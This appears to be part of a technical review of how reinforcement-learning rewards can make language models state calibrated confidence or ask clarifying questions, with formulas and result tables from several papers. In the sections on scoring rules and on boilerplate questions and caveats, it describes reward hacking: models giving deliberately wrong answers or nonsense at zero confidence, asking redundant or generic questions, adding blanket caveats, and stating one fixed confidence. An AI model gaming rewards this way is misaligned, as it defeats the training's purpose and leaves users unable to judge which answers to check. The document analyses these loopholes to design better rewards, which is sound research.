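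Onagh and Nayebi's figures support the claim that explicit specifications reduce overconfidence, but not their broader conclusion that specifications improve calibration. The third group's predictions were about as far from the results as the first group's, but too low instead of too high. Underestimating a program may be safer, since it leads to extra checking instead of undetected errors. The second group's small average gap is also weak evidence of good judgment, because individual overestimates and underestimates can cancel out and the difference from the first group could be due to chance (p = 0.154). After everyone revised their program to meet a new requirement, the second group underestimated its results by 17.4 points, while the gaps in the other two groups hardly changed.

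The hidden tests cover the stated requirements and also rules that the researchers considered plausible for such programs. For example, "typical working hours" might end at 17:00 or 18:00, and participants could not know which the tests would require. Some of the first group's overconfidence may therefore come from programs that did what the participant wanted but not what the researchers had in mind. The third group faced the same tests, but its members had to write down many of the choices that the description left open, so they had more reason to expect that the researchers might have chosen differently.

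## Can training reward calibrated uncertainty?

Models are overconfident partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that receive higher rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, nothing discourages the model from sounding certain about a guess. Rewards that also depend on the model's confidence can make that confidence much more accurate on questions like those used in training. The improvement carries over only partly to other subjects, and most of the experiments use factual or mathematical questions instead of code.

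### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and any other response earns 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a wild guess is better than declining. The reward also does not depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model claims to be 10% or 100% sure.

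When the two readings of the duplicates task are equally likely, a model that guesses silently has a 47.5% chance of delivering the intended program, as calculated in the previous section. The guess earns 0.475 points on average, while a clarifying question earns 0 if the exchange ends there. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found the same incentive to guess in nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed, including SWE-bench.

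Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence would get the same scores. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed, but the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

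### Announcing a penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold $t$ to the instructions of existing tests. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This is the rule that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested, written in terms of the threshold instead of the penalty. The expected score for answering is

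$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that penalty belongs to a threshold of two thirds.) A threshold of 0 brings back ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

The instructions have to state the threshold because the best behaviour depends on it. A model that guesses freely does best when the penalty for wrong answers is small, while a large penalty favours a cautious model. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adapt to it and do well at every setting. Researchers can then compare the model's accuracy at different thresholds without asking it for a confidence number.

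On the duplicates task with a threshold of 75%, guessing without asking earns (0.475 − 0.75)/0.25 = −1.1 points on average, so declining, which earns 0, is better. But a useful clarifying question also earns 0, so the model has no reason to ask rather than decline. This changes if the conversation continues and the reward comes at the end. If the user's reply raises the chance of success to 95%, the final program earns 0.8 points on average, minus any penalty for asking. Kalai and colleagues' analysis leaves out such cases, where the error depends on something outside the prompt, as when a user asks about phones and means landlines.

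### Can a model learn to follow the threshold?

An earlier attempt to train with this penalty failed because the model behaved the same way at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm. For each question, GRPO takes the rewards for a group of answers, subtracts the group's average from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

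Suppose half of a group's answers are wrong and the other half are "I don't know". At a threshold of 50%, the rewards are −1 and 0, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives adjusted rewards of −1 and 1. At a threshold of 90%, the rewards are −9 and 0, with an average of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, but the adjusted rewards are still −1 and 1. Whenever a group contains only two different rewards, the division removes the difference between a small penalty and a large one. Most groups in training contained only one or two different rewards.

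RLEC, a method from He and colleagues, leaves out the division. Very large penalties could then dominate training, so RLEC multiplies all rewards at threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$ and gradually raises $b$ from 0 to 1. Because this factor is positive, it does not affect whether answering is worthwhile.

Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model decline 49% of questions instead of 19%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The model had therefore learned to react to the threshold, although its accuracy remained below the requested 90%.

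The largest shortfall was on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, of which the model could correctly answer only about 5%. Averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%, RLEC's accuracy was 38 percentage points too low, compared with 39 points for a model trained on a right-or-wrong reward. RLEC's score on these questions was less negative, which means it declined to answer more often, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the shortfall fell from 26 points to 9.

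### Rewarding an honest number

Damani and colleagues have the model state its confidence instead of declining. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence $q$ from the reward for correctness. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$R = z - (q-z)^2.$$

A right answer with full confidence earns 1 point, a wrong one with full confidence loses 1 point, and a wrong one with zero confidence earns 0. The expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as shown for the Brier score, so the expected reward is

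$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence to state is $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model still earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns an average of 0.49 points, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

A logarithmic score also favours honest confidence, but it breaks this second property. The reward would be $z + z\ln q + (1-z)\ln(1-q)$. With honest confidence, an answer that has a 10% chance of being right earns

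$$0.1 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.9\ln 0.9 \approx -0.23.$$

An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model gives it zero confidence. Any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right earns less than that on average, so on hard questions the model would earn more by writing nonsense and rating its confidence at 0%.

The squared error causes the same problem if it has too much weight. With weight $w$, the expected reward for honest confidence is $p - w\,p(1-p)$. For $w = 2$ this equals $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and 50%. The likeliest answer always has the highest expected reward only if $w$ is at most 1, the value in RLCR. Damani and colleagues point out that earlier methods rewarded calibration alone, which lets a model get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

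### How well RLCR works, and how far it transfers

For training, Damani and colleagues changed HotpotQA so that a third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence as a number. The table compares RLCR with the right-or-wrong reward, and with a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were correct.

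| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| The same, with confidence from a second model | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from lowering the model's overall confidence to a realistic level. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would have scored 0.235. On the other six datasets, RLCR's calibration error was about half that of the model rewarded only for correctness, but still seven times as large as on HotpotQA.

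The reward mattered more for calibration than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. Adding the analysis to the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of RLCR raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, but more than halved response length.

Damani and colleagues also trained models on 15,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy as the right-or-wrong reward. Training the model first to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

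Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, used RLCR to train a different 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, then tested it on coding problems from LiveCodeBench. The model solved 36.1% of them, with an ECE of 0.218. All of the calibration error was overconfidence, so the model's average stated confidence must have been about 58%.

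Their own method, RLCM, interrupts the model's reasoning at several points and samples several immediate answers at each. A probe estimates from the hidden state how likely each interrupted attempt is to succeed. The reward increases with the gap in the probe's confidence between points that mostly lead to right answers and points that mostly lead to wrong ones. On LiveCodeBench, RLCM had an ECE of 0.051 and solved 38.9% of the problems.

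The two errors are not directly comparable, because the model states its own confidence in RLCR, while a probe estimates it in RLCM. Even a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward had an ECE of only 0.130 when a probe supplied its confidence. In a fairer comparison where every version used a probe, scoring confidence only at the end gave an ECE of 0.224 on AIME problems from 2024. Scoring it at several points gave 0.064 with the squared error and 0.061 with RLCM's reward, so most of the gain came from scoring confidence more often.

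None of these tests used underspecified programming tasks, but we can infer from the formula what RLCR could teach a model about them. Suppose the training set contained many ambiguous tasks and the model always chose the most common reading. On each task, the hidden tests would either accept or reject that reading. If the model could not tell these tasks apart, it would earn the most reward on average by stating a confidence equal to the share of them on which its program passed. It could therefore learn to be less certain about ambiguous tasks in general, without being able to name the other reading. It would also learn how often test authors choose the same reading it does, which may differ from how often users do.

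### Correcting the reward model

RLCR needs answers that a program can check. Many requests have no single right answer, so developers use a reward model instead. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to pairs of identical responses. They found that reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the version with the higher confidence score, even for responses that people had rejected. This resembles the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues measured.

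Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. PPO-M retrains the reward model with high and low confidence scores attached to the same responses, so that it prefers high confidence on responses people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence $s$ from the response, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares it with a running average $\Delta$ of earlier rewards:

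$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5).$$

If the average is 1.0 and a response earns 1.5, stating 90% raises its reward to 1.9 and stating 10% lowers it to 1.1. If a response earns 0.5, stating 90% lowers its reward to 0.1 and stating 10% raises it to 0.9.

In tests on six datasets, both methods lowered ECE compared with ordinary training. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, PPO-M reduced ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

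PPO-C's formula does not favour honest probabilities, however. The reward is linear in $s$, so a model maximises it by stating 100% for a response it expects to be above average and 0% for one it expects to be below, rather than an intermediate value such as 70%. Both methods also use people's preferences as a stand-in for correctness, although the better of two responses can still be wrong.

### Training the confidence number directly

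Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without reinforcement learning. After a model has answered a question, they look at the probability $u_i$ that it assigns to each possible confidence number $i$ from 0 to 100, and adjust the model to reduce

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} u_i\left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

If the answer is wrong and the model assigns 80% probability to stating "90" and 20% to stating "10", the expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.65. Shifting probability from "90" to "10" lowers this error. In theory, the model ends up stating the whole-number percentage closest to its true chance of being right.

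The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that and four other question sets. The average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral 8B. For Qwen2.5-7B it fell only from 0.38 to 0.29, and it was still 0.42 on HotpotQA after training.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can estimate its chance of being right before it starts a problem or after it has an answer. If it solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the right estimate beforehand is 75%. The later estimate is about one particular attempt, which is either right or wrong. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask the model for both estimates. They reward the first for matching the success rate over all attempts at the problem and the second for matching the result of the individual attempt, and they keep the usual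 reward for correctness.

On mathematics problems like those in training, the second number had an ECE of 0.028 for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.092 for RLCR under the same conditions. For a larger model, the gap was smaller (0.022 versus 0.029). Finlay and colleagues used results on these same problems to choose which version of each model to keep, so the figures may make calibration look slightly better than it is.

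The results on other subjects are more informative. The smaller model's ECE was 0.08 on general knowledge questions, about half of RLCR's, and 0.09 on graduate-level science questions, about two thirds of RLCR's. On SimpleQA it was still 0.30. To test whether the two targets mattered, the researchers swapped them. With the targets swapped, the smaller model was slightly better calibrated on mathematics problems, but both models were worse calibrated on all three other sets.

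The reasoning changed the estimates only a little. On subjects outside the training data, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

### Why training can get stuck on high numbers

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three models before any such training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. They call this starting distribution of stated confidence the confidence prior.

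If the model states a number with probability $\pi_i$, the expected reward for that number is $r_i$, and the average reward is $\bar r$, then the pressure to change how often it states the number is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

A number that the model states once in a thousand responses therefore receives very little of this pressure, even if it would be the right one. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the model mainly moved between a few high numbers. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was less than 10% lower. The formula in *ConfTuner* also gives unlikely numbers little weight, which may be one reason Qwen2.5-7B improved so little in that paper.

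The remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range of confidence levels the model states before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result. If 60% of the attempts succeed, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The model then learns to state these targets from an equal number of examples for each value. It learns to state low confidence after wrong answers without learning to imitate the reasoning that led to them.

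Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT lowered the average ECE of all five methods in the study. For RLCR, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and accuracy rose by almost two percentage points on both. All five methods still had an ECE between 0.17 and 0.19 on other subjects. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered the AUROC on other subjects from 0.66 to 0.61, so it is not enough by itself.

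### Rewards for asking

A model can ask a question to remove its uncertainty instead of only warning the user with a low confidence number. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to ask questions about shortened bug reports before a separate agent tries to fix the bug.

To estimate which information matters, they first used 700 shortened reports to fit a model that predicts the agent's success from the categories of information present. They then calculated how much each category contributes to the prediction. The table shows the resulting weights in CLARITI's reward and the share of questions that GPT-5 and CLARITI asked about each category.

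| Category | Example of missing information | Weight | GPT-5 | CLARITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
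| External references | A link to documentation | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. The paper is also inconsistent about which information is missing most often. In its table, error information is missing from 65% of underspecified reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but in its text the figures are swapped. If the table is right, the most important information is also the most often missing, which contradicts one of the paper's main conclusions. The weights are also specific to bug reports. Expected behaviour has a low weight here, but it is what the duplicates task leaves out and the only thing that matters there.

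The user also has to be able to answer the question. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user can see or do, such as sharing an error message or running a test command. Unanswerable ones were about, for example, the order in which the program's internal components run. Real users may know more or less than the report contains.

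CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores from a judge model. The scores measure whether the questions avoid asking for information already in the report, differ from one another and from questions about other reports, are answerable, and concern important categories. A set of questions that fails one check scores zero on the later ones. The table shows the results on 250 reports, with GPT-5 simulating the user.

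| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the reward for importance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| None needed (full report) | 41.6% | 0 | |

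CLARITI closed three quarters of the performance gap between shortened and full reports. It led GPT-5 by only three bugs but asked 41% fewer questions. Training did not increase the share of its questions that were answerable, and almost two thirds remained unanswerable. Removing the reward for answerability nearly eliminated the benefit of training but lowered the answerable share by only three percentage points, so that share alone does not explain why the training worked.

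All the test reports were underspecified, so the experiment does not show whether CLARITI would refrain from asking questions about a complete report. However, CLARITI asked none about one report for which all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable.

### Boilerplate questions and caveats

Models can learn to earn a reward without learning the behaviour it was meant to encourage. Without CLARITI's first check, the model asked for facts that the bug report already stated. For example, when a report said that a build fails with exit code 1, it asked which exit code the build returns. Without the second check, it learned to ask general questions about versions and reproduction steps that suit almost any bug report.

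Caveats are even easier to add indiscriminately. A single "assuming" is enough to avoid VERA's penalty, and including it on a clear task would not be penalized. A model trained on this score could therefore add "assuming the usual interpretation" to every response, and users could not use the caveat to decide which responses to check.

Confidence numbers have a similar loophole, since a model can state its overall success rate every time. One of the methods that Finlay and colleagues compared with CALIBER, which asked for confidence only before reasoning, came close to doing this. With that method, the larger model had an excellent ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.51. Its Brier score of 0.143 was almost exactly what a model with its accuracy would get by always stating the same confidence. CALIBER had a better Brier score of 0.115, so a reward based on that score gives more credit for informative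 confidence, while a judge that simply rewards caveats does not distinguish informative caveats from uninformative ones.

CLARITI comes closest to training on a judge's assessment of ambiguity, but its judge scores questions rather than how a model handles an unresolved point in its reasoning. None of the methods above trains a model on a score like VERA's, so their results do not show whether such training would improve reasoning or only add caveats.

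Rewarding the outcome would make boilerplate caveats less useful. For each ambiguous training task, researchers could randomly choose one of its known readings as the intended one and have a simulated user answer questions based on that reading. With two equally likely readings, a silent guess would succeed at most half the time, and a caveat would earn nothing unless it led to the right program. A question would be worthwhile only if the answer improved the model's chances enough to outweigh the penalty for asking. The training set would also need clear tasks, so that a model could not do well by questioning every request.
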